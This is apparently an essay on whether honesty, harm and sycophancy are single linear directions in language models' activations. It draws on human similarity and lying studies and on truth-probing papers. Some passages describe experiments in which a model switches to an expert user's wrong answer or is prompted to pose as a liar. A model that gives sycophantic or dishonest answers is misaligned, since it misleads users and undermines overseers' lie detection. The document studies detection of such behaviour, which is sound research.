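The example against the triangle inequality also fits a linear code. Give each country one feature for being in the Caribbean and another for communist politics:

- Jamaica is (1, 0)
- Cuba is (1, 1)
- Russia is (0, 1)

The inner product counts shared features, so it is 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1 for Cuba and Russia, and 0 for Jamaica and Russia. These scores break the multiplicative rule that Yearsley and colleagues derived from the triangle inequality, since 0 is less than 1 × 1. When they asked 191 people to rate these countries, 41% broke the rule, compared with the 25% expected from random ratings. But each feature is still a single direction. A probe that uses only the first number picks out the Caribbean countries, and one that uses only the second picks out the communist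 ones.

Straight-line distances between the same three points obey the triangle inequality. Jamaica and Russia are about 1.4 units apart, less than the 2 units through Cuba. The inequality is violated only if similarity is measured by counting shared features. People's ratings are therefore only indirect evidence of how they represent things, because the ratings also depend on how people compare them.

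Tversky and Gati's stronger result was that people's judgements cannot satisfy both the triangle inequality and the rule that distances along a dimension add up. Vectors can represent such judgements as well. *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) uses Shepard's exponential law to construct a representation whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality but have an upper limit and do not add up along a line.

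### Linear claims do not need angles

Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of neural networks. Researchers may claim that a concept is a constant displacement, that a probe can read it, or that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. None of these claims requires an inner product between activations, which would define angles and lengths in the space.

Stretching one axis of the activation space can greatly change the angle between two concepts without changing how well a probe can detect them. For example, two concepts with displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but stretching the first axis threefold turns the displacements into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Adjusting a probe's weights can offset the stretch. Before the stretch, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives the activation (3, 1) a score of 4. The stretch moves that activation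 to (9, 1), and a probe with weights (⅓, 1) still gives it a score of 4.

A cosine therefore also assumes that each axis has the right scale. This assumption is weakest in attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on other tokens. Attention computes a "query" for one token and a "key" for another and takes their inner product. Stretching some axes of the queries and shrinking the same axes of the keys by the same factor leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the cosines between keys. Those cosines therefore depend on a choice of scale that has no effect on what the model computes.

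This argument does not apply to the running total that passes from layer to layer, where most probing for honesty and harm takes place. Cosines measured there do describe the trained model, but Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should show that these cosines stay the same across training runs before generalising from them.

Tversky's findings are about similarity, so they are relevant to claims that rest on cosines, distances or nearest neighbours. For example, if a researcher reports that a model's honesty vector is "close" to its kindness vector, we can reasonably ask whether this closeness matches any human notion of similarity.

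### Human findings that do threaten a single direction

The first reason a concept might not be a single direction is non-convexity, since a single direction requires both the concept and its absence to be convex in the model's activations. But evidence that a human category is non-convex comes from a psychological space, and a model may arrange the same examples so that the category is convex.

Relational concepts, including similarity itself, are a more direct threat to linearity. The score for resemblance to a fixed object is linear, but when both objects vary, the inner product multiplies their features. With a single feature and the same weights as before, the contrast model gives a score of 1 if both objects have the feature, 0 if neither does, −0.5 if only the first does and −0.2 if only the second does. The matching pairs score higher, but they are at opposite corners of a square,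 so no flat boundary can separate them from the mismatched pairs (the exclusive-or pattern). A model could therefore represent every feature linearly and still have no direction for "these two things match" until it computes the comparison. Lying has a similar structure because it involves a mismatch between a statement and a belief.

The third threat is that the weights of features change with context. In the studies behind Tversky's diagnosticity principle, people judged England and Israel less similar when the other countries in the set invited them to group Israel with Syria and England with France, as *Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments* recounts. Suppose that in a conversation about hurricanes, a country counts as "like Cuba" if it is in the Caribbean, and in a conversation about the Cold War, it counts if it is communist. Let the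 first number be 1 for hurricanes and 0 for the Cold War, and let the other two be the features from before:

| Conversation and country | Activation | Like Cuba? |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes, Jamaica | (1, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Hurricanes, Russia | (1, 0, 1) | No |
| Cold War, Jamaica | (0, 1, 0) | No |
| Cold War, Russia | (0, 0, 1) | Yes |

The midpoint of the two positive cases is (½, ½, ½), and so is the midpoint of the two negative cases, so no flat boundary can separate positive from negative, even though topic, geography and politics are each perfectly linear. A probe trained only on conversations about hurricanes would look perfect on those conversations but get every Cold War case wrong.

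This is a problem for safety concepts if, for example, "harmful" depends on intent in one setting and on physical danger in another. The model may solve it by computing the final judgement and storing that along one direction, just as a network can store the product that solves the either-or problem. The human findings show which concepts require this extra computation, and therefore where a probe is most likely to fail on new contexts, but they cannot settle whether the model performs it.

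### Similarity ratings from language models

All of this assumes that models have inherited human judgements of similarity, and the evidence for that is uneven. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, to rate the similarity of the 21 country pairs from Tversky and Gati's study on a scale from 0 to 20. They varied the wording of the question and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, giving 96 combinations.

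The researchers looked for two patterns they expected in people. Similarity ratings should be higher when the less prominent country comes first, and the difference should disappear when one prompt asks for both orders. Only nine of the 96 combinations showed both patterns. GPT-4 showed them with the wording closest to the original study, but at only one of the four temperatures.

Even nine may be too high a count, because chance alone would produce about five results in the predicted direction at the significance threshold Uprety and colleagues used. Three of the eight successful combinations they list also used the question "how similar are" the two countries, which has no subject or referent, so Tversky's theory predicts no asymmetry for it. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models largely lack significant asymmetry.

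This is weak evidence that the models differ from people, because the human effect was less than half a point on the same scale and Aguilar and Medin mostly failed to find it in their own experiments. Newer models may also behave differently.

Models match people much better on perceptual similarity. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models rated the similarity of pairs of colours, musical notes and other sensory qualities. The researchers then turned the ratings into spatial maps, as Shepard had done with people. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. For musical notes, similarity fell as the interval grew but rose again at the octave, so the best-fitting arrangement was a helix with one turn per octave. The models had learned mostly from text rather than from sights or sounds.

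*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) applies the same method to numbers. The question "how similar are these?" doesn't specify which properties to compare, so the ratings depend on which ones the model gives weight to.

People and models may use different properties to judge which everyday words are similar. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared which two words they paired in sets of three. In examples where the models disagreed with most people, the people seemed to pair words by association, such as "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint". The models more often paired words of the same type, such as "cat" with "rat" and "dryer" with "dishwasher". The paper presents this difference only as a possibility, because it rests on a few examples chosen because people and models disagreed on them.

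### From ratings to activations

A model's similarity ratings are behaviour, and they do not show the geometry of its activations. The colour wheel, for example, is a map of GPT-4's answers. The method used to draw such maps is based on the assumption that similarity is a distance, and it will produce a map from any set of ratings. GPT-4 might store colours in a circle, or it might store facts about colours in some other form and compute each rating when prompted.

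Asymmetric ratings also wouldn't show that a model stores features nonlinearly, since a system can store every feature linearly and still produce them, as in the nine-feature example. In a language model, order effects could have another cause, because the model processes text from left to right. In "North Korea is similar to China", the activation for "China" can depend on "North Korea", but not the reverse. Order could therefore affect the rating even if the model represented both countries as equally prominent.

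Post-training can make a model's answers a poorer guide to its underlying associations. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are bad at management, it advised against stereotyping. But when they gave it a list of words to assign to "Julia" or "Ben", it often put "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "management" and "salary" with Ben. Ku and colleagues treat such tests as a way to study models whose activations are not public. Both results are behavioural, so neither shows how the model represents gender.

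Other researchers compute similarity directly from a model's activations. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares such scores with human ratings of 999 word pairs and with over 450,000 human choices of the odd one out among three objects. These comparisons are good tests of overall agreement, but they cannot show whether a model shares the asymmetries in human similarity judgments, because neither the ratings nor the choices depend on which item comes first.

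*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026), a review of such comparisons, calls the step from model to human data a linking hypothesis. To link activations to human judgements, a researcher must choose a layer, a way to handle words that span several tokens, and a measure of similarity. They must also decide whether to represent a category such as "bird" by the activation for the word or by the average over many birds. Each choice can change the result, and the chosen measure may not correspond to anything psychological. Prompting a model for ratings avoids these choices, but the answers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and some models generally tend to say yes.

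Shah and colleagues also warn that a good overall fit can hide a failure on the comparison an experiment was designed to make. In the country ratings, for example, the human asymmetry is so small relative to the differences between pairs that a symmetric model could match the average ratings almost exactly and still predict no asymmetry.

Human similarity ratings for honesty or harm may not reflect a model's activations. Even a perfect match would not show that those activations affect what the model does, which is what a developer needs to know.

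### A network with asymmetry built in

In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) built a layer that computes the contrast model, rather than looking for human similarity in existing models. They argue that the inner products and cosines in ordinary networks are psychologically implausible because they are symmetric. Direct comparisons between two vectors with these measures are symmetric, but the claim is too strong for a whole language model. Attention computes queries and keys with different matrices, so the score for token *a* attending to token *b* need not equal the score for *b* attending to *a*.

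Their layer learns a set of feature vectors. An object has a feature if the inner product of the object's vector and the feature's vector is above zero, and the size of the inner product measures how strongly it has the feature. The layer then uses the contrast model to compare its input with learned prototypes, such as one for each word or species of bird. Training adjusts the features, the prototypes and the weights θ, α and β together. Each feature is still a direction with a flat boundary, so even a network designed around Tversky's critique relies on linear features.

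A single Tversky layer can solve the either-or problem, which a single linear layer cannot. For example, let the two features be (1, −2) and (−2, 1):

- The input (1, 0) has the first feature, and (0, 1) has the second.
- The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have neither, because none of their inner products is above zero.
- The prototype (−1, −1) has both features, and the prototype (0, 0) has neither.

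With the same weights as before, the input (1, 0) scores 0.8 against the first prototype and −0.5 against the second, while (1, 1) scores −0.4 and 0. Choosing the more similar prototype gives the right answer for both of these inputs and for the other two. This works because the layer leaves out any inner product below zero, which bends the boundary. It doesn't depend on asymmetry, since the example also works with α and β both set to 0.5.

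Doumbouya and colleagues then replaced layers in larger networks. When they left the other layers of an image model unchanged, it identified 44.9% of birds correctly with a Tversky layer and 36.0% with a linear layer. When they trained the whole network, starting from existing weights, the results were almost the same (83.7% and 83.6%).

They also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a small collection of news text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the "shared" versions, the model uses the same word vectors for both reading and predicting.

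| GPT-2 version | Perplexity, linear layers | Perplexity, Tversky layers | Change in number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, separate word vectors | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| Pretrained, shared word vectors | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |
| From scratch, separate word vectors | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| From scratch, shared word vectors | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |

The Tversky layers did better in three of the four comparisons and had far fewer parameters in the two models trained from scratch. But those two models predicted text poorly with either type of layer, and the best result came from ordinary linear layers. The Tversky features started from random values even in the pretrained models, which may have put them at a disadvantage there.

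The trained networks had α greater than β, so the distinctive features of an input counted for more than those of a prototype. This matches Tversky's focusing hypothesis about people. It does not show that asymmetry caused the gains, because the new layers also added a cut-off at zero and a shared set of features. A more direct test would train the same network twice, once with α and β free to differ and once with them forced to be equal.

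## What the human concepts of lying, harm and flattery predict

Whether a linear probe can read a concept depends on how the concept is built from simpler ones, and on which of those simpler concepts the model has already computed. Experiments on lying and harm show fairly well what the simpler concepts are and how people combine them, but for flattery the prediction has to start from a definition.

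### Lying as a weighted sum

Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype semantics*, argued that the English word "lie" has a prototype instead of a strict definition. In a prototypical lie, the speaker says something false, believes it is false, and intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these three elements being present or absent, and 67 American English speakers rated from 1 to 7 how clearly the character had lied.

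Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, repeated the experiment in four other languages with adapted stories. These are the average ratings from the original experiment and two of the repetitions, with 102 Indonesian and 81 Mandarin speakers:

| Elements present in the story | English | Indonesian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6.96 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
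| Believed false, intent to deceive | 5.16 | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| False, believed false | 4.70 | 5.25 | 4.42 |
| Believed false only | 4.61 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
| False, intent to deceive | 3.66 | 5.05 | 5.56 |
| Intent to deceive only | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| False only | 2.97 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| None | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.90 |

English speakers gave the most weight to belief. Comparing the four stories that contain an element with the four that lack it, belief added about 2.6 points, intent 1.5 and falsity 1.0. If each element counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the ratings are roughly

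rating ≈ 1.6 + 2.6 × believed false + 1.5 × intent + 1.0 × false

This formula has the same form as a linear probe. It comes within about half a point of each of the eight averages and accounts for 93% of the variation between them. If a model had a direction for each element, those directions could be combined into one that ranks these stories much as English speakers do.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and only eight averages to match. The errors also follow a pattern. The average rating rises by 2.6 points from no elements to one, by only 0.8 from one to two, and by 2.5 from two to three. An average near the middle of the scale may mean that people disagreed about whether the statement was a lie, rather than that each person considered the statement partly a lie.

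The weights vary by language. For Indonesian speakers, falsity added 3.1 points, intent 1.4 and belief only 0.7. If ratings above 4, the midpoint of the scale, count as lies, English speakers classed only the four stories in which the speaker believes the statement is false as lies, while Indonesian speakers classed only the four in which the statement is actually false. A story about a nurse who mixes up patients' records and says something false by mistake scored 2.97 in English and 5.44 in Mandarin.

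Part of this difference may come from the words used in the questionnaires. Adha cites an argument that the Japanese word *uso*, usually translated as "lie", can mean that a statement is untrue without blaming the speaker. The cultures may therefore agree more about dishonesty than they appear to from the ratings. But a researcher who translates the label "lie" and trains a probe in each language could still get probes for different concepts.

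### Disputed cases

Even in English, people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In one of the eight stories, a girl says she is sick to avoid a test, believing she is well, but turns out to be sick after all. Adha recounts a dispute about cases like this. When people had to choose whether a speaker "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied", only about 10% chose the first option. Other researchers then added to both options that the statement had turned out to be true, and 81% said that the speaker had lied. The added words may have made it clear that the question was about lying, not about whether the statement was true. Together with the original ratings, this suggests that most English speakers do not think a statement has to be false to be a lie.

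A second dispute is over whether statements that mislead without being false can be lies. If you saw Ann last night and, when asked whether you did, reply that she has been ill, you may suggest that you did not see her. Philosophers have usually called this deception but not lying. In *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer tested 14 such scenarios on 400 people and found evidence that the ordinary concept of lying may be broader. If so, a lie detector has to compare the speaker's beliefs with both what the statement literally means and what it implies.

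### Honesty as a match

The element with the most weight in English, believed falsity, is not a property of the statement or of the belief alone. It is a mismatch between the two. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question. Let *s* be what they say and *b* be what they believe, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

| Said (*s*) | Believed (*b*) | Honest? | *s* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | +1 |
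| −1 | −1 | Yes | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | No | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | No | −1 |

The honest answers are at two opposite corners of a square and the dishonest answers are at the other two, so no straight line separates the honest answers from the dishonest ones. This is the same either-or pattern as in the Othello case.

If the four cases are equally common, every weighted sum of *s* and *b* has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With weights of 1 and 1, for example, the honest answers score 2 and −2 and both dishonest answers score 0, so one honest answer ranks above both dishonest ones and the other below both. With a cut-off at 1, the same probe classifies three of the four cases correctly (75%), so accuracy can make it look better than it is.

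As with any either-or pattern, a linear probe can succeed if the model stores the product *s* × *b* along a separate direction. A model might learn to do this because it helps predict text. For example, a character who has just lied is more likely to be caught out later, whatever the lie was about.

A narrow dataset can make a probe appear to detect this feature when it doesn't. If a researcher uses only questions to which the believed answer is "yes", every honest answer is "yes" and every dishonest one is "no", so a probe that detects only the word "yes" separates them perfectly. On questions to which the believed answer is "no", the same probe gets every case wrong and its AUROC is 0. A reversal like this suggests that the probe detects only the answer or only the belief, rather than whether they match.

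The truth of a statement has the same structure. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" are both true, although the first affirms a correct claim and the second denies an incorrect one. A model has to combine whether the claim is correct with whether the sentence negates it before it can represent truth along one direction. Truth should still be easier to compute than honesty, because the model does not need to represent a speaker's beliefs.

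When the model is the speaker, falsehood and dishonesty nearly coincide, because a dishonest answer is one the model takes to be false. A probe that detects truth could then be mistaken for one that detects lying. Researchers can separate the two concepts with stories about other speakers, such as the nurse who makes an honest mistake and the girl whose true excuse most English speakers consider a lie.

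### Harm as a template

The psychologists Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. Their example is a sentence about a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who then cried. "Gish" is not a word, but readers still judge that the man did something immoral. According to the theory, people compare an act with a template of harm, and the more closely it fits, the more immoral it seems.

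The harm template lies at an extreme, not in the middle of a convex region, where one might expect a prototype to be. Greater intent or more severe damage does not make an act fit the template less well. Harm in this sense is more like "hot" than "lukewarm", so a single direction could capture its degree.

"The man hit the child" and "the child hit the man" contain the same words, but the first fits the template better because the child is more vulnerable. A model has to work out who did what to whom before a single score can reflect this difference.

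People also disagree about who or what can be a victim. Schein and Gray list animals, the environment, future generations and immortal souls as possible victims, and they attribute much moral disagreement to these differences. According to the *Morality* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people also differ in how much weight they give to intentions and outcomes. A researcher who labels examples as harmful or harmless therefore has to choose whose judgement to follow, and a direction estimated from one set of labels may not fit another.

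### Harm as several kinds

Schein and Gray argue that perceived harm underlies all moral judgement. Moral foundations theory instead proposes several kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and, more recently, liberty. In this theory, failing to help an injured person violates care, and viewing deviant pornography violates purity.

Landy and Bartels (2018), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, tested how people group these violations. They told 372 people about one thing a person had done, such as pushing into a long queue, and asked how likely that person was to do something else, such as driving past an injured man. The six kinds of violation were about equally wrong on average, so people could not simply group them by severity.

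People judged that someone who had violated care was fairly likely to violate authority (56%), fairness (52%) or loyalty (52%), and vice versa. The figures were lower for liberty (45%) and purity (37%). Care, fairness, loyalty and authority formed one cluster with bad manners, while liberty and purity fell outside it. Purity was hardly a category, since people thought someone who had committed one purity violation was only 36% likely to commit another.

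Some of these differences could reflect how common each act is. In a further experiment, Landy and Bartels measured how much the first act raised the estimated likelihood of the second. Their grouping still did better overall than one based on moral foundations theory, but it was the better fit for only 62% of participants. The task also measures which acts people expect from the same person, which can differ from how similar the acts are. A cruel person may also be rude, for example, even though cruelty and rudeness are very different.

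Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that representations of physical and psychological harm converged in the same brain region, the precuneus. Representations of purity violations converged in a different region, and those involving disease were also distinct from those involving sex. This supports treating harm to people as one category, separate from purity. It is only weak evidence about directions, because two concepts can share a brain region without sharing a direction within it.

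The philosopher Martin Peterson applied conceptual spaces more directly to morality, proposing that moral principles are regions around prototypical cases. Researchers tested this by asking 475 engineering students to compare ten cases, two for each of five principles, such as fairness and precaution. They drew a map from the average ratings of the students who passed their checks. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together. In two dimensions, the map did not separate the autonomy cases from the fairness cases.

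Individual students agreed much less than the averages suggest, and the correlation between two students' ratings averaged between 0.2 and 0.3. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, most of the maps were no better than chance. The cases therefore form pairs, but there is little evidence of a stable arrangement of those pairs relative to each other. None of the five principles is harm itself, so the study is only indirectly relevant to a harm probe.

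Even if there are several kinds of harm, one linear boundary may be enough to separate them all from harmless requests. Suppose a model has one feature for violence and another for fraud, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. A harmless request is (0, 0), a violent one (1, 0) and a fraudulent one (0, 1). A probe that adds the two numbers and sets its cut-off at 0.5 catches both violence and fraud. But a probe trained only on violence learns the direction (1, 0) and gives fraudulent requests the same score as harmless ones, so its AUROC on fraud is 0.5, or chance.

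The dyadic account predicts better detection of fraud. If the model also has a feature for damage to a victim, violence becomes (1, 0, 1) and fraud becomes (0, 1, 1). The difference in means between violent and harmless requests is then (1, 0, 1), so fraud scores 1 and harmless requests score 0. The main disagreement between the two theories therefore becomes how well a probe trained on one kind of harm detects another.

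### Flattery and sycophancy as roles

Flattery depends on a relationship between speaker, listener and motive. "Your essay is brilliant" is flattery if the speaker thinks the essay is poor and wants to please its author, but not if the speaker believes the praise, even if the essay is poor. Dedre Gentner, Arthur Markman and other psychologists study relational and role-governed categories, whose members need not resemble one another. A guest, for example, is anyone who has a host. Piantadosi and colleagues make the same point about causes, noting that lightning is a cause only in some contexts.

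None of the experiments on lying and harm above asked people to rate flattery or sycophancy, so the prediction here is based on definitions and not on similarity data. The simplest case is sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with a claim it takes to be false. Let *a* be +1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and let *t* be +1 if it takes the claim to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false. Only the corner (1, −1) is sycophantic agreement. The score

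*a* − *t* − 1

is 1 at that corner, −1 at the two neighbouring corners and −3 at the opposite one, so a straight line separates sycophantic agreement from everything else.

However, the direction a researcher finds depends on the comparison. Comparing agreement with false claims to disagreement with false claims gives a difference in means of (2, 0). This direction detects agreement of any kind, so it will flag a model that correctly agrees that Paris is in France. Comparing agreement with false claims to agreement with true claims gives (0, −2), which detects false claims even when the model corrects them. Sycophancy probes should therefore typically fail by raising false alarms. A researcher needs examples of agreement and disagreement with both true and false claims to find a direction for the combination of agreement and falsehood.

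Sycophantic agreement looks simpler than honesty only because this coding treats agreement, which is a match between the user's answer and the model's, as a single feature. If we code the user's answer, the model's answer and the model's belief separately, sycophantic agreement occurs at (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). These are opposite corners of a cube, so no flat boundary separates them from the other six corners. We should therefore expect a single direction only if the model computes agreement first. This seems likely, because agreement affects the wording of the whole reply, starting with phrases such as "You're right".

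In both sycophantic cases, the model also says something it does not believe. That element of lying mattered most to English speakers, so by that standard sycophantic agreement is a kind of lie, and a good lie probe should detect it. If the probe does not, it may have learned only a narrower kind of lie, or the model may have come to accept the user's claim.

Undeserved praise has a similar structure, except that the model praises work it rates as poor instead of agreeing with a false claim. One direction might cover both behaviors if the model represents their shared motive of pleasing the user. If it represents only the separate components, a probe trained on agreement might not detect undeserved praise.

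### Predictions for language models

The predictions below came after many published probing results, so they test whether the account is consistent with the evidence and are not blind forecasts.

| Concept | Human structure | Predicted geometry in a model | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | A match between what the statement asserts and the facts | One direction, once the model has combined the claim with any negation | A linear probe trained on affirmative and negated statements fails on new topics at every layer |
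| Lying | A weighted sum of believed falsity, intent and falsity, in which believed falsity is a mismatch | One direction if the model computes the mismatch, with reversals for probes trained on only one believed answer | A linear probe trained on all four combinations of said and believed fails at every layer, or it scores honest mistakes as high as lies |
| Harm | A graded template with an agent and a victim, and probably several kinds | A shared direction plus others for particular kinds, so that probes transfer partly between kinds | Probes trained on one kind of harm are at chance on every other kind, or detect every other kind as well as their own |
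| Sycophantic agreement | A conjunction of agreeing and taking the claim to be false | One direction if the model computes agreement, with false alarms for probes trained on a narrow comparison | A linear probe trained on all four corners fails at every layer, although separate probes for agreement and truth succeed |

To refute a prediction, probes must fail at every layer, because a model may compute a match or a conjunction only partway through its layers. For lying, the model's behaviour must also show that it can lie deliberately, because a probe has no lying to detect in a model that only makes mistakes.

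## Truth and honesty

Probes for truth and honesty can detect three different things: whether a statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, and whether the model is saying what it takes to be true. Suppose a model knows the capital of France but wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia. It could then give four kinds of answer:

| The model's answer | True? | Does the model take it to be true? | Honest? |
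|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Lyon is the capital of France" | No | No | No |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Yes | No | No |

Truth and belief differ only when the model is mistaken, and many datasets leave such cases out. Belief and honesty match when the model speaks for itself, but they can differ when it reads, translates or recites someone else's sentence. Lie-detection researchers usually define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing encourages it to lie.

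### Truth and the word "not"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models, using short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They read the activation at the full stop, where the model seems to summarise the sentence. Activations for true and false statements separated clearly in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Changing the activations along the truth direction made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

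Probing methods had more trouble with negation. Earlier that year, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had tested two older methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed in very basic ways, for example on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, even if language models have beliefs, these methods were unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons.

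A probe may detect likely text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed a fix that uses two directions. The first separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, true statements fall on one side of false ones if they contain "not" and on the other side if they don't. The resulting classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

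"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fall on the same side of the direction that reverses, so this direction tracks whether the underlying claim is correct, ignoring the "not". The claim's correctness is one of the two things that determine truth in the matching example from the previous section. The general direction represents the result of combining the claim with the negation.

This explains how a probe trained only on statements without "not" can fail. In those statements a correct claim is always a true statement, so the probe uses both directions. Suppose an early layer represents the claim with a strength of 2 and truth with a strength of 1. "Paris is in France" is then at (2, 1), a false statement without "not" is at (−2, −1), and the difference in means points along (2, 1). Using (2, 1) as the probe's weights:

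- "Paris is not in Spain" is true, but its underlying claim is incorrect. It is at (−2, 1) and scores −3.
- "Paris is not in France" is false, but its underlying claim is correct. It is at (2, −1) and scores 3.

The probe therefore ranks the false statement above the true one. If a later layer represents truth with strength 2 and the claim with strength 1, the weights become (1, 2). The true statement then scores 3 and the false one scores −3.

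*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this change in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. Their AUROC on these statements recovered in the middle layers.

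At layer 7, the direction for the claim explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. Variation grows with the square of strength, so the ratio of their strengths is close to the 2-to-1 ratio in the example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more than the direction for the claim. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of truth.

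The plots by Marks and Tegmark also fit this account. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for ordinary and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. If the two components were equally strong, the directions would be (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles.

These results support the prediction that truth has one direction once the model has combined the claim with any negation. Better evidence comes from a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", which share almost no vocabulary with statements about cities. At layer 25, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, including negated ones and ones that join two facts.

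A language model can learn to represent truth without being trained to label statements, because doing so can help it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. This shows one way a truth direction can arise, though real training data may produce it differently.

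### Harder statements and other prompts

The direction becomes less reliable when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about lists of five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". On these statements, a probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on two-city lists, which can be checked by comparing two facts without counting, reached only 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

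These failures may reflect the model's mistakes. The labels are the correct answers, and Poulis and colleagues did not check what the model would have answered. If the model miscounts the German cities, a probe that perfectly detects its beliefs would disagree with the labels and appear to fail at detecting truth.

The prompt also matters. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. At some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse when tested with it. But the question improved transfer from arithmetic to cities. Even probes trained on sums with two operations reached 0.96 with the question, but they transferred weakly without it.

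In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied correct answers instead of true statements. They found a direction for each task by averaging the difference between correct and incorrect answers over 50 questions. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions) were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.15. In a third model, they partly aligned. The direction for science questions also worked on related subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

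One explanation is that the science direction partly detects plausible answers, which are often wrong in a test about misconceptions. A direction estimated from 50 labelled TruthfulQA questions identified the correct answer 72 to 81% of the time, while the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct only 29 to 40% of the time. The models may therefore represent the difference between truth and popular belief without using it to choose answers. But 50 questions could also be enough for the direction to pick up how TruthfulQA words its correct answers.

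### One concept of truth or several

The most thorough test of whether truth has one direction is Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta chat model. They collected true and false examples of five types:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
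- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** correct and incorrect verdicts on whether an action is wrong.

They added two sets that they describe as lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to establish its own answers. They then repeated the questions with a biography in which an expert user favoured one option. In the lying examples, the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the honest examples, the user favoured the model's original answer and the model repeated it.

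For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world and supplied a true or false statement as its reply. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

Probes for each domain had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from the same domain. Probes for the five truth types transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on both lying sets. A single probe trained on all the domains performed about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

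The poor result on inverted lying is weak evidence about lie detection, because English speakers would probably not consider a true statement a clear lie when the model also takes it to be true. A probe that detected only factual truth would have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and one that detected only whether the reply follows the prompt would have an AUROC near 1. The probes' score of 0.55 suggests that they detected a mixture of the two.

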